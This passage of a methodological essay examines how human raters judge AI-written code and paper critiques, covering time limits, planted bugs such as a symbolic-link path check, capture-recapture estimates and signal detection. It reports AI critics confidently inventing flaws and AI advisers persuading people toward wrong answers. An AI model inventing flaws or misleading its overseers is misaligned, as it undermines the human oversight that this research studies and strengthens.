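| The longer limit helps on both | Five minutes is too short for almost anything | Raise the limit for every item |
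| Raters do badly on hard criticisms under both limits | They lack knowledge or tools | Let them run code, or hire people who know the library |
| Raters do well everywhere under both limits | Five minutes is enough | Keep the short limit |

With only 60 ratings of hard, false criticisms under each limit, the pilot can detect only large effects. Even if the ratings were independent, accuracy would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifteen minutes may also be too short for some claims, so the third result in the table justifies trying a few of the hard criticisms with no limit before hiring anyone new.

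The search for omissions needs its own time limit. If a single limit covers the whole form, raters can spend all of it on the listed criticisms and answer the question about omissions from memory. The researcher could give a separate group 10, 30 or 50 minutes to list the serious flaws in a program before they see any critique, and find out when extra time stops revealing new flaws.

### Signs that time is too short

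During the main study, the researcher can check the timing records for the same problem. The clearest sign is ratings bunching up at the limit, as they did in the study by Wen and colleagues. If raters took an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed, many were probably still working when they had to answer.

Very short times are harder to interpret. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two people scored each of a set of AI answers, and in 8.36% of cases their scores differed by more than two points. Often one of them had given several answers the same score after a very brief look, or had taken more than 1,000 seconds, possibly because their attention had wandered. The researchers dropped these cases. Doing so removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the hardest items and make the raters look more reliable than they are.

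Raters who work quickly aren't always careless. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very fast rater, a professional reader, partly because excluding that person changed the overall result no more than excluding a much slower rater. This check shows that the fast rater didn't distort the result, but it doesn't show that the ratings were right. The researchers also plotted each person's times in order, which can reveal raters who speed up as they tire.

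It is therefore better to compare a rater's times with that rater's usual pace than with other raters' times. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational scoring, capped each rater's longest times at that person's own 95th percentile because some records included breaks of many hours. It used the median time of three raters as one sign of an item's difficulty and a split vote as another. The two signs were related, but raters can deliberate for a long time and still all agree. An item that takes everyone a long time should have a longer limit even if nobody disagrees about it.

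Raters' written comments can also show the effects of a time limit. If the form asks what they checked, raters may write "looks right" instead of notes such as "ran it with an empty list" as the limit tightens. They may also stop naming omissions on longer pieces of work, where there should be more to find.

Disagreements can be the most useful sign of whether raters need more time, if the raters discuss them afterwards. The raters of conceptual arguments did this when their scores were far apart. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with the reason for the change, and the original rating stayed on record. A researcher who keeps such records can count how many disputes end with someone admitting to having missed a line of the program or paper. If most of them do, raters need more time or more care. If both raters have seen the same evidence and still disagree, a longer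 limit is unlikely to help.

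## Testing whether raters miss real flaws

Comparing disputed ratings only helps with flaws that at least one rater noticed. If a critique leaves out a serious bug and no rater spots it, they will all agree on the answer "nothing missed". To find out how often this happens, a researcher needs work containing a serious flaw that the researcher knows about and the raters don't.

Omissions need this special treatment because they are the hardest thing to rate. The rater has to find a flaw that the critic missed, and a rater who finds none can't tell whether the critique was complete or whether the rater and critic both missed the same flaw.

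### Inserting a flaw

McAleese and colleagues developed their version of the test for training and evaluating CriticGPT. Suppose ChatGPT had written a safe version of the "/safedir" function. It uses Python's `realpath()`, which follows symbolic links to the files they lead to, and then compares directories with `commonpath()`. The procedure would go like this:

1. A contractor edits the code to add a subtle bug. Replacing `realpath()` with `abspath()`, which doesn't follow links, would be enough. The function still blocks "/etc/passwd" and "/safedir_other/x", but a link inside "/safedir" can now lead anywhere.
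2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an AI critic on the edited code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
4. Other contractors, who haven't seen the description, review the edited code and write critiques. AI critics do the same.
5. Raters who do have the description judge whether each critique mentions the bug.

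The third step is meant to remove easy bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce it, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. Even a strict rule would let most bugs through. If the critic catches a bug with probability c on each attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time.

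An inserted bug would also be too easy to find if the edit left a superficial trace. To check this, the researchers trained models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, so the edits probably left no such trace.

This procedure measures how well people and models find flaws, but a small change would make it measure how well raters notice what a critique omits. The researcher picks a critique that doesn't mention the inserted bug, such as one with two fair remarks about file modes and error messages, and asks raters whether it missed anything serious. Raters have to name the flaw, because otherwise someone who always answers "yes" would get a perfect score. The researcher should also include some critiques that mention the bug, and some code that experts have checked thoroughly and found sound, to see how often raters report omissions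 that don't exist.

### Contractors and models

McAleese and colleagues didn't run that second version, but they found that CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques both caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did.

The third step makes this result more convincing because it favoured bugs that AI critics sometimes missed, while no step favoured bugs that people missed. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on bugs inserted in the same way, but the prompted ChatGPT model had no such training and also beat the contractors. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely have outperformed their models, but these contractors are the relevant comparison for anyone who hires raters from a similar pool. AI critics have also improved since. OpenAI found that the later code reviewer described by Trębacz and colleagues caught more problems and made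 fewer false claims when it could search the whole code base and run programs.

The nearest evidence on omissions comes from contractors who started with a pre-filled AI critique they could edit. They often deleted the AI's comments, but less often added their own. With CriticGPT's help, they wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT may have left little to add, but it's hard to tell because the people who rated comprehensiveness had a description of one known bug and would have had to find any others themselves.

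### The "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also looked for flaws that raters had missed in ordinary work. They took ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless", and had CriticGPT write a critique of each answer. When the critique described a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that the first rater had called flawless.

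The first raters may have missed real flaws that CriticGPT pointed out, but the critiques may also have persuaded contractors to mark down good answers. The contractors' verdicts are not enough to tell these effects apart. The paper's abstract gives the first explanation, which is the more natural one, and counts "hundreds of errors" in the supposedly flawless data. Contractors who saw a critique were also answering a different question, because they judged whether a problem already described to them was serious instead of rating the answer from scratch.

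The two samples differ as well. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. If CriticGPT was any good at picking out bad answers, unaided raters would have marked down more than 6% of the ones it picked. At the extreme, all the answers that unaided raters would mark down could be among them. If CriticGPT claimed a problem in a share q of the answers, the unaided rate for those answers could then be as high as 6%/q:

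| Share of answers in which the critic claims a problem | Highest possible rate without critiques |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6% |
| 75% | 8% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 25% | 24% |

In the last row, the difference in samples could explain the whole gap. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often CriticGPT claimed a problem, so we can't tell which row applies. The extreme case is unlikely because the critic would have to flag every answer that a second rater would mark down.

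Saunders and colleagues had already tested whether critiques help raters find real flaws or just persuade them that flaws exist. They asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect, and to record what the flaw was. Other raters then listed the problems they found in each summary, some working alone and some with eight AI-written critiques. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error. Persuasion can't explain the extra detections, because the flaws were real.

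The 27% is striking because conditions were so favourable. The raters had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. The task was also fairly easy. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people understand this kind of summary quite well and can evaluate one in about ten minutes. Evidently, raters who think they've been thorough can still miss most of the flaws someone has tried to hide.

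The people who wrote the flawed summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73% of those from raters working alone and 71% of those from raters with critiques. These similar rates suggest that the critiques didn't mostly persuade raters of things that weren't true. However, raters with critiques made more criticisms overall. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. On ordinary AI-written summaries, seeing critiques lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and some of that drop probably came from invalid criticisms.

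These results make it likely that many of the problems behind the 24% were real. They don't show how many, because CriticGPT was a different critic working on different material. A better experiment would use only answers in which the critic claims a problem, and show the critique to a random subset of the contractors. The difference between the two groups' ratings would measure the critique's effect. Domain experts who don't know the contractors' ratings could then judge how many of the additional low ratings were deserved. Showing contractors critiques that are known to be false would also test whether they wrongly accept them.

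### Planted errors in peer review

Medical journals tested their reviewers with inserted errors long before AI critics existed. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found 29% to 33% of the major errors, averaging 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The researchers had randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and the training made only a slight difference.

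With catch rates like these, a rater's "nothing missed" is weak evidence that a critique is complete. Suppose half of all critiques omit a serious flaw, and raters notice 30% of those omissions and never report one that doesn't exist. Raters would then say "nothing missed" about all the complete critiques, which are 50% of the total, and about the incomplete ones whose omissions they didn't notice, which are another 35%. That answer would be right 50/85, or 59%, of the time, compared with 50% if the researcher simply assumed every critique was complete.

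Reviewers who report few errors may have noticed more. In another BMJ test, according to the journal's former editor Richard Smith, none of 300 reviewers found more than five of eight inserted errors. One of the reviewers, Oxford professor Trisha Greenhalgh, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that the paper had more fatal flaws than were worth listing. Her review named three and offered a fuller list on request, but the journal never asked for one. Such tests count only the flaws that reviewers report, and a busy expert may stop listing them once there are enough to reject the paper.

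This probably explains some of the low counts, but the results from Schroter and colleagues suggest that it isn't the main reason. If reviewers mostly stopped once they had enough to reject a paper, those who didn't reject it should have reported more errors, but they reported fewer. The error reviewers detected most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the trial hadn't assigned patients to treatments fairly. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. Someone who noticed such a serious error would probably have reported it rather than let the paper through.

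Greenhalgh's objection matters more when researchers compare people with AI critics. A model will write 50 comments about one paper, whereas a person may get bored and stop sooner. McAleese and colleagues thought that contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. In a fairer test, researchers would tell people to list every serious flaw, including those that seem superfluous to mention, and pay them for the time. They could also compare only the three flaws that each reviewer, human or AI, ranks as most serious.

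These experiments concern people who write reviews. Journal editors are closer to raters of critiques, since they judge other people's reviews. The older experiment with medical editors that Goldberg and colleagues mention is a 1998 *JAMA* study led by Callaham. It covered 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers. Editors scored each review from 1 to 5, and 124 of the reviewers also reviewed the fictitious manuscript. Reviewers' average scores from the editors correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

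The correlation accounts for only about 28% of the variation in flaws reported (0.53 squared). It also uses each reviewer's average score, which evens out some of the random variation in individual ratings. A single rating of a single review would probably predict less, and studies of AI critiques usually have only one rating per critique.

The study also tested whether an editor could identify discerning reviewers by how often they recommended acceptance or how often the journal's decision matched their advice. Both measures were poor predictors of whether a reviewer would find the flaws.

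### Inserted flaws and natural ones

Researchers now use the same method to test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. For example, Litvak removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best AI system caught 71 of the final 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were deletions. One removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about this, but no sentence in the edited paper was wrong.

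The exact scores are uncertain because a language model decided whether each comment matched an inserted error, and Litvak spot-checked only a few of its decisions. A more basic limit, which Litvak acknowledges, is that inserted errors can measure recall (the share of real flaws that a critic catches) but not precision (the share of its claims that are true). The best system made 512 comments, and only about 70 of them had to concern inserted errors. The rest could point to real flaws in the original papers, or they could be nitpicks or inventions. Since the systems that made more comments also tended to catch more errors, ranking them by recall alone would favour long critiques.

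Experts can estimate precision by judging every comment, as Kim and colleagues' scientists did, but then the researcher depends on the raters again. Researchers can measure recall only for inserted errors, and Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely inserted errors resemble the errors in real papers, or how common each type is.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the resemblance. The researchers had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers on artificial intelligence, each time rewriting one passage so that it conflicted with the rest of the paper. People who read 50 of the altered passages rated 34% as not fitting with the neighbouring sentences and 8% as obviously written by AI. A reviewer could notice something odd about such a passage without understanding the science.

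The researchers also tested AI reviewers on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors. Every system did worse on these. With four attempts, the team's own system caught over 70% of the inserted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, but it found only 26% of the real errors when a similar complaint counted as a match, and 16% under strict matching.

Unnatural wording may explain some of this gap, but the two sets of papers also differed in other ways. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers. The authors' explanations were also sometimes too vague to match. One mentioned only a flaw in "Lemma 9". The AI reviewer had raised doubts about the proof of Lemma 9, but the strict grader didn't count this as finding the error.

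McAleese and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with inserted bugs harder for people to catch than natural ones. But their natural bugs came from answers in which an earlier rater had already pointed out a clear problem, so each was a bug that a person could find. Errors in withdrawn papers are likely to be harder to catch than average, because the authors missed them at least until they had posted the paper. Researchers can only use natural flaws that someone has found, and how those flaws were found affects how hard they are to catch.

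Inserted flaws can therefore be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on who inserts them and how. Training on inserted flaws can also skew which errors a critic reports. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among its inserted training bugs. For a rating study, it is safer to use both kinds of flaw and report the catch rates separately. Bugs that users reported after a program's release are a good source of natural flaws, because the people who found them weren't reviewing the code.

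### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Catch rates for inserted flaws don't show how many natural flaws remain in a particular piece of work. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate by comparing the lists of flaws that two raters made independently.

Suppose the first rater finds 10 real flaws in a program, the second finds 8, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The second rater has found 4 of the first rater's 10, or 40%. If the second rater finds 40% of all flaws, then 8 is 40% of the total, so the total is 20. In general,

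N ≈ (n_1 × n_2) / m,

where N is the total number of flaws, n_1 and n_2 are the numbers that the two raters found, and m is the number that both found. Together the raters have found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, which leaves about 6 that neither has seen.

With so few shared flaws, the estimate depends heavily on how the researcher matches them. If one of the 4 shared flaws is really two different bugs on the same line, only 3 matches remain and the estimate rises to about 27. With 5 matches, it falls to 16.

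The method also assumes that finding a flaw tells us nothing about whether the other rater will find it. This is usually false, since flaws that are obvious to one rater tend to be obvious to the other, and hard flaws are hard for both. Suppose the program really has 30 flaws, and 10 of them are so obscure that neither rater has any chance of finding them:

| | Flaws | Found by first rater | Found by second rater | Found by both |
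|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Obscure flaws | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The raters' lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 20. But 16 flaws are unseen, not 6. The problem remains if the raters have a small chance of finding the obscure flaws. If p and q are the two raters' chances of finding a particular flaw, the estimate tends towards

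N × (average p × average q) / (average of p × q).

When the same flaws are hard for both raters, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages, so the estimate is too low.

Litvak's results show how strong this effect can be. If the 11 systems in the main results had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed about one error in 6,500. Instead, all 11 missed the same 7 errors out of 100. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, but all 7 errors were deletions, which suggests that this type of error was hard for all of them.

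Two other problems raise the estimate. If one rater looks mainly for security problems and the other for slow code, their lists will overlap less than their skill would suggest. Invented flaws also lengthen the lists without adding many matches. Suppose two of the flaws on each list in the first example were invented, and none of these appeared on both lists. The correct estimate would be 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, not 20. Somebody therefore has to confirm the flaws before counting them.

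Inserted flaws offer another way to estimate the total number of natural flaws. If raters find 6 of 20 inserted flaws, their catch rate is 30%. If they also find 9 natural flaws, there may be about 30 natural flaws in all. Litvak suggests applying this method separately to each type of error, and points out that it fails for a type that no system catches, because a catch rate of zero gives no estimate. The method also relies on inserted flaws being about as hard to find as natural ones.

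The two methods are worth using together. If a researcher inserts 20 flaws into a long program and the capture-recapture estimate from the raters' lists of those flaws is only 12, that estimate is 40% too low, and the estimate for natural flaws is probably too low as well. An estimate close to 20 is mildly reassuring, but there may still be natural flaws of a kind that neither the raters nor the researcher would have thought of.

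## Testing whether raters accept invented flaws

According to McAleese and colleagues, at least one of CriticGPT's two objections to the encryption program describes an invented flaw. Readers can't tell which from the tone, because both objections, one about the discarded tag and one about the library's name, describe a specific danger with the same confidence.

A rater can check the objection about the tag by running the code. If the rater encrypts a message, changes one byte of the result and decrypts it, the program returns altered text without an error. This happens because the program calls only `decrypt()`, while according to PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers*, a program has to call `verify()` or `decrypt_and_verify()` to check the tag.

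Running the code doesn't settle whether `Cryptodome` is the "preferred" name, because the program's import of `Crypto` works either way. The rater has to consult an outside source, such as PyCryptodome's *Installation*, where the developers don't call either name preferred. They do warn that the package that installs as `Crypto` interferes with the older PyCrypto library if both are present, and they recommend that package only for applications that run in an isolated environment. If a programmer followed CriticGPT's advice by changing only the import line, the program wouldn't start, because `Cryptodome` comes in a separate package.

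This objection is presumably the invented flaw, but a rater would have a good case for marking it "partly true", so it would make a poor test question. To measure how often raters accept invented flaws, a researcher needs criticisms that are false beyond reasonable argument.

### Building the test

The CriticGPT form asked raters whether a critique contained a fake problem, but the researchers had no known correct answers to check the ratings against. One way to get them is to take a true criticism and change the code so that the criticism becomes false. For example, the criticism "An existing symbolic link inside '/safedir' can give access to a file outside it" is true of the `abspath()` version of the "/safedir" function and false of the `realpath()` version, which follows links before testing the path. Half of the raters see the criticism with one version, and half see it with the other.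 Since the wording is identical, raters can't use its tone or length to judge whether it is true and have to look at the code.

Experts should still check each item, because whether a criticism is false can depend on a single word. Without "existing", someone could object that an attacker might swap in a link after the file is checked but before it is opened, which would make the "false" criticism partly true.

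Criticisms made this way may differ from those that AI critics invent unprompted, such as a preferred name that no documentation mentions. As with inserted flaws, it is therefore safer to add natural examples. Experts with no time limit can collect these from real critiques, though they will find only the inventions they recognise.

The researcher then mixes the false criticisms with true ones in the same layout, doesn't tell the raters which are which or how many are false, and records both kinds of error:

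| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True criticism | Correct | Wrongful rejection |
| False criticism | Wrongful acceptance | Correct (a catch) |

The wrongful acceptance rate is the share of false criticisms that raters accept, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of true ones that they reject. The two rates need to be read together, because a rater who rejects everything has a wrongful acceptance rate of zero. "Cannot tell" answers need a separate count because they can be correct, as when a rater is asked about the name `Cryptodome` before opening the documentation.

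A random sample of real criticisms may contain too few false ones to measure how often raters accept them. Making half of the test items false solves this, but raters who often see false criticisms may become more suspicious than in ordinary work. It may be better to scatter the known false criticisms thinly through the study. If raters wrongly accepted 60% of 50 such criticisms, each rated once, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

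### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

A closely related published study comes from education. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons. Twelve experts watched and scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

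The researchers replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. After removing cases where the right answer was unclear or required knowledge from outside the video, they had 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores for comparison.

| What the experts judged | Number | Share they disagreed with |
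|---|---|---|
| Planted score too high ("false positive") | 9 | 51% |
| Planted score too low ("false negative") | 17 | 40% |
| Correct score | 80 | 10% |

Dong and colleagues call undeserved praise a false positive and undeserved criticism a false negative, which can mislead readers interested in critiques. An invented flaw is closer to undeserved criticism, so the relevant catch rate is the 40% for false negatives, not the 51% for false positives.

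An error counted as caught if the expert's agreement was 1 or 2. Experts who chose the neutral 3 counted as having missed the error, though some may have been suspicious. Experts caught bigger errors more often: 29% of those that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four.

The experts had some advantages. They had already watched the video and scored it themselves, and they could verify every error from the video. But a low score is vaguer than a criticism such as "this function ignores symbolic links", so it gives a rater less to check. The 10% is also uncertain, because a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments decided which scores were correct, and some of the experts' "false alarms" may have been fair objections.

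Experts who failed to object to an error also did not necessarily adopt it. They revised their own score in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions, about 11 cases, moved towards the error. Researchers could therefore find far more wrongful acceptance by asking raters whether they agree with a criticism than by asking them to act on it.

### Separating skill from strictness

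A rater can catch more invented flaws by being more discerning or just by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that every criticism arouses some degree of suspicion, that the amounts follow a normal distribution, and that the rater rejects a criticism when suspicion passes a threshold. *D-prime* is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by false criticisms and by true ones, in standard deviations:

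d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With a catch rate of 40% and a wrongful rejection rate of 10%, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. With 51% and 10% it would be 1.31. A rater who can't tell true from false at all has a d′ of 0.

The experts' full range of answers provides a check on the model. Experts caught the 26 planted errors 44% of the time overall. Under the model, that rate implies that a random planted error should look worse to an expert than a random correct score about 79% of the time. Dong and colleagues measured 77%, so the model fits reasonably well.

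The table below shows what happens when a rater with a d′ of 1.03 judges 100 criticisms, 20 of them false, and only the accepted ones are kept. The rater's skill is the same in every row, and only the strictness changes.

| False criticisms caught | True criticisms rejected | Criticisms kept | Share of kept criticisms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 94 | 83% |
| 40% | 10% | 84 | 86% |
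| 60% | 22% | 70 | 89% |
| 80% | 43% | 50 | 92% |

If raters are as strict as the experts in the EduPanel study, filtering raises the share of true criticisms only from 80% to 86%. With the 51% catch rate, 82 criticisms would remain, 88% of them true. The rejected criticisms are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to use them as examples of invented flaws, because 8 are false and 8 are true.

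Telling raters to reject anything doubtful, as Kim and colleagues did, moves them to a lower row of the table but doesn't make them better at telling real flaws from invented ones. Only better evidence, more time or more knowledge would raise d′.

Adding raters can make a group worse at catching false criticisms. If three raters err independently at the rates above and the majority decides, the group catches only 35% of false criticisms, fewer than one rater does, because each rater misses most of them. The group is still more accurate overall, but only because it rejects just 3% of true criticisms. If a single rejection is enough to send a criticism to an expert, the expert must check 78% of the false criticisms and 27% of the true ones, or about 37 of every 100 criticisms. Real raters share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

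The test can also correct a count of false criticisms in the main study. If raters reject a share r of all criticisms, catch a share c of the false ones and wrongly reject a share w of the true ones, the real share of false criticisms is

(r − w) / (c − w).

In the example, raters reject 16 of 100 criticisms, and (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) gives the correct answer of 20%. When raters aren't very discerning, a small error in w can change the estimate a lot. If the researcher had measured w as 8% instead of 10%, the estimate would be 25%, and at 12% it would be 14%. A researcher who plans to use this formula needs plenty of known true criticisms as well as known false ones.

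### Which parts of an AI's argument mislead people

A catch rate doesn't show what made the false claims convincing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by varying how much of an AI assistant's output people saw. Participants checked facts rather than rating critiques, but the assistant's output had much the same parts as a critique. For a sentence written by an AI model, the assistant searched the web, quoted passages as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict and a level of confidence.

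The researchers had ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, check the sentences. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The results below come from 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so trusting it blindly was a bad strategy.

When participants saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict, 86% of their answers were correct if the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for people working unaided. But when the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. Showing the assistant's confidence as well didn't prevent this, and people also relied too much on a verdict shown with only a confidence level. A verdict shown alone caused no statistically significant harm.

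Participants who saw only the search results and quoted passages scored 79.3% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for people working unaided. No other display improved scores when the assistant was right without lowering them when it was wrong. One likely reason, which Jain and colleagues also raise, is that the passages could be accurate and useful even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

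Participants over-relied on the assistant even though the interface warned them in several places that the summaries and evidence might mislead them, and described the verdict as a prediction that could be incorrect. Showing two opposing arguments prevented over-reliance, but it also didn't help participants when the assistant was right. Participants in this condition had twice as much text to read as in any other, and may have ignored it.

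The advantage of showing evidence faded in a later round with the same pool of people. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. Results from testing a display on new raters may not hold after a month of work.

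A form could show the rater only a critique's claim at first, and hold back its explanation, language about severity and any expression of confidence until the rater has looked at the evidence. This wouldn't remove the verdict completely, since a claim such as "this is a bug" is a verdict.

### Whether raters learn to distrust a bad critic

Raters may not notice when a critic keeps inventing flaws, even after seeing many critiques. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people didn't adjust to a bad adviser unless someone told them the right answers.

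Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. In the experiment most relevant to invented flaws, the adviser then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which participants had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how often it succeeded.

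| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, giving four wrong answers in a row did not hurt the adviser. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment that used questions people were unsure about, advisers with perfect records succeeded 90% of the time and those with terrible records 89%. Raters of critiques usually work without feedback, so experience alone probably won't teach them which critic to distrust.

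Feedback isn't a complete solution, though, because it made people much more likely to accept a false claim from an adviser that had been right before. If raters learn that a critic is nearly always correct, they may stop checking and accept the few flaws it invents. It seems wise to give raters feedback on practice items but hide which critic wrote each one, so that they learn to check claims rather than trust particular critics.

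Removing the adviser's arguments made people harder to mislead, but it also took away reasons they could use to judge the answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons. Hints changed people's minds on the final question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. On the earlier questions, among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, conversations changed their minds 81% of the time when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints changed their minds 25% of the time when the adviser was right and 32% when it was wrong. This comparison was exploratory, and the true and false answers came from advisers with different records.

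Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones, in an experiment where all participants got feedback. On the final question, people gave in to false claims 63% of the time when they came from the AI and 33% of the time when they came from a human. The AI's messages were about four times as long. If raters of critiques behave similarly, they will miss more invented flaws from an AI critic than from a human one, and that one-sided error can reverse a ranking. A test that compares critics should therefore include known false criticisms written in the style of each.

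These advisers were told to persuade and could reply to objections for up to five minutes. Raters can't get replies from a written critique, so its influence may fall between that of a hint and that of a conversation.

### Checking 316 errors that an AI flagged

Experts who know the subject and can consult the original work should do better than the participants in these experiments. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used such experts to validate a GPT-5-based tool that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. One model flags possible mistakes and another removes those it classifies as false. The tool flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, each of which had at least one flag the tool classified as potentially substantive. The experts confirmed 263 of the 316, a precision of 83.2%.

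The raters were the study's own authors, who divided the papers among themselves at random. They mention that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a mistake was substantive, so more than one person must have considered some of the flags. But they don't say how many people judged each flag, and they report no agreement figure for whether the mistakes were real. They also had a stake in the result because they had built the tool.

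Some of the confirmations are very convincing. One paper included a theorem that its method never gives two different graphs the same representation. The tool flagged a step in the proof, and the human reviewer went further and constructed two different graphs with the same representation. Any reader can verify that example without trusting the reviewer or the tool.

Most of the false flags that the reviewers caught had simple causes. In one case, the software that converts papers into text had dropped a square root sign, so the tool flagged a convergence rate of 1/n when the paper had correctly given 1/√n. In another, the tool flagged an unusual symbol that the paper had clearly defined. Reviewers can catch such mistakes by opening the paper, and Bianchi and colleagues found the conversion errors fairly easy to recognise.

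It is harder to know whether the 263 include subtler inventions. The second model had already removed flags it classed as unconvincing, so the false ones that remained may have been unusually plausible. The reviewers accepted 83.2% of the flags, a share that equals the tool's precision only if their errors cancel out. If they caught 90% of false flags and wrongly rejected 2% of true ones, the formula above gives a precision of 83%, which matches the published figure. If they caught only 60% of false flags, it gives about 75%. Nobody measured these rates, but the reviewers could have done so by mixing known false flags into each other's lists.

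### Choices of display and order

The experiments suggest several changes to how raters see a critique, though none of them tested these changes on critique rating itself.

In earlier experiments cited by Jain and colleagues, people relied less on AI advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. These results support having raters record their own view first. The experts in the EduPanel study did so, which may be why so few of them moved their scores towards the planted errors, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

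The critique can then appear in two stages. The rater first sees only the claim, the place it refers to and any relevant documentation, and gives a provisional answer. For the encryption program, the rater would see the claim "The library's preferred name is `Cryptodome`" beside the installation instructions. The rater then reads the critic's explanation and may change the answer. Recording both answers shows how often the explanation led raters to recognize a real flaw and how often it led them to accept an invented one. Any statement about severity or confidence can come after the rater has decided whether the claim is true.

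The evidence should come from the original work, not from the critic's quotation. A rater who saw only the converted text with "1/n" would have had good reason to accept the complaint about the missing square root. A program can check that quoted passages are exact, but a person must look for context that the critic left out.

Accepting a criticism should take as much effort as rejecting it. If the form asks for a reason only when the rater rejects something, a tired or hurried rater can save time by accepting everything. Asking "What did you check?" in both cases removes that incentive.

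A researcher can test the whole arrangement by randomly assigning raters to the usual display or the staged one and showing both groups the same mixture of true and false criticisms. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of false criticisms that raters accept would take about 170 ratings of such criticisms under each display, and more if the same few items recur. The researcher should compare d′ as well as this acceptance rate, because a display that only makes raters more suspicious will also lead them to reject more true criticisms.

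## Judging critiques of flaws the raters could not have found

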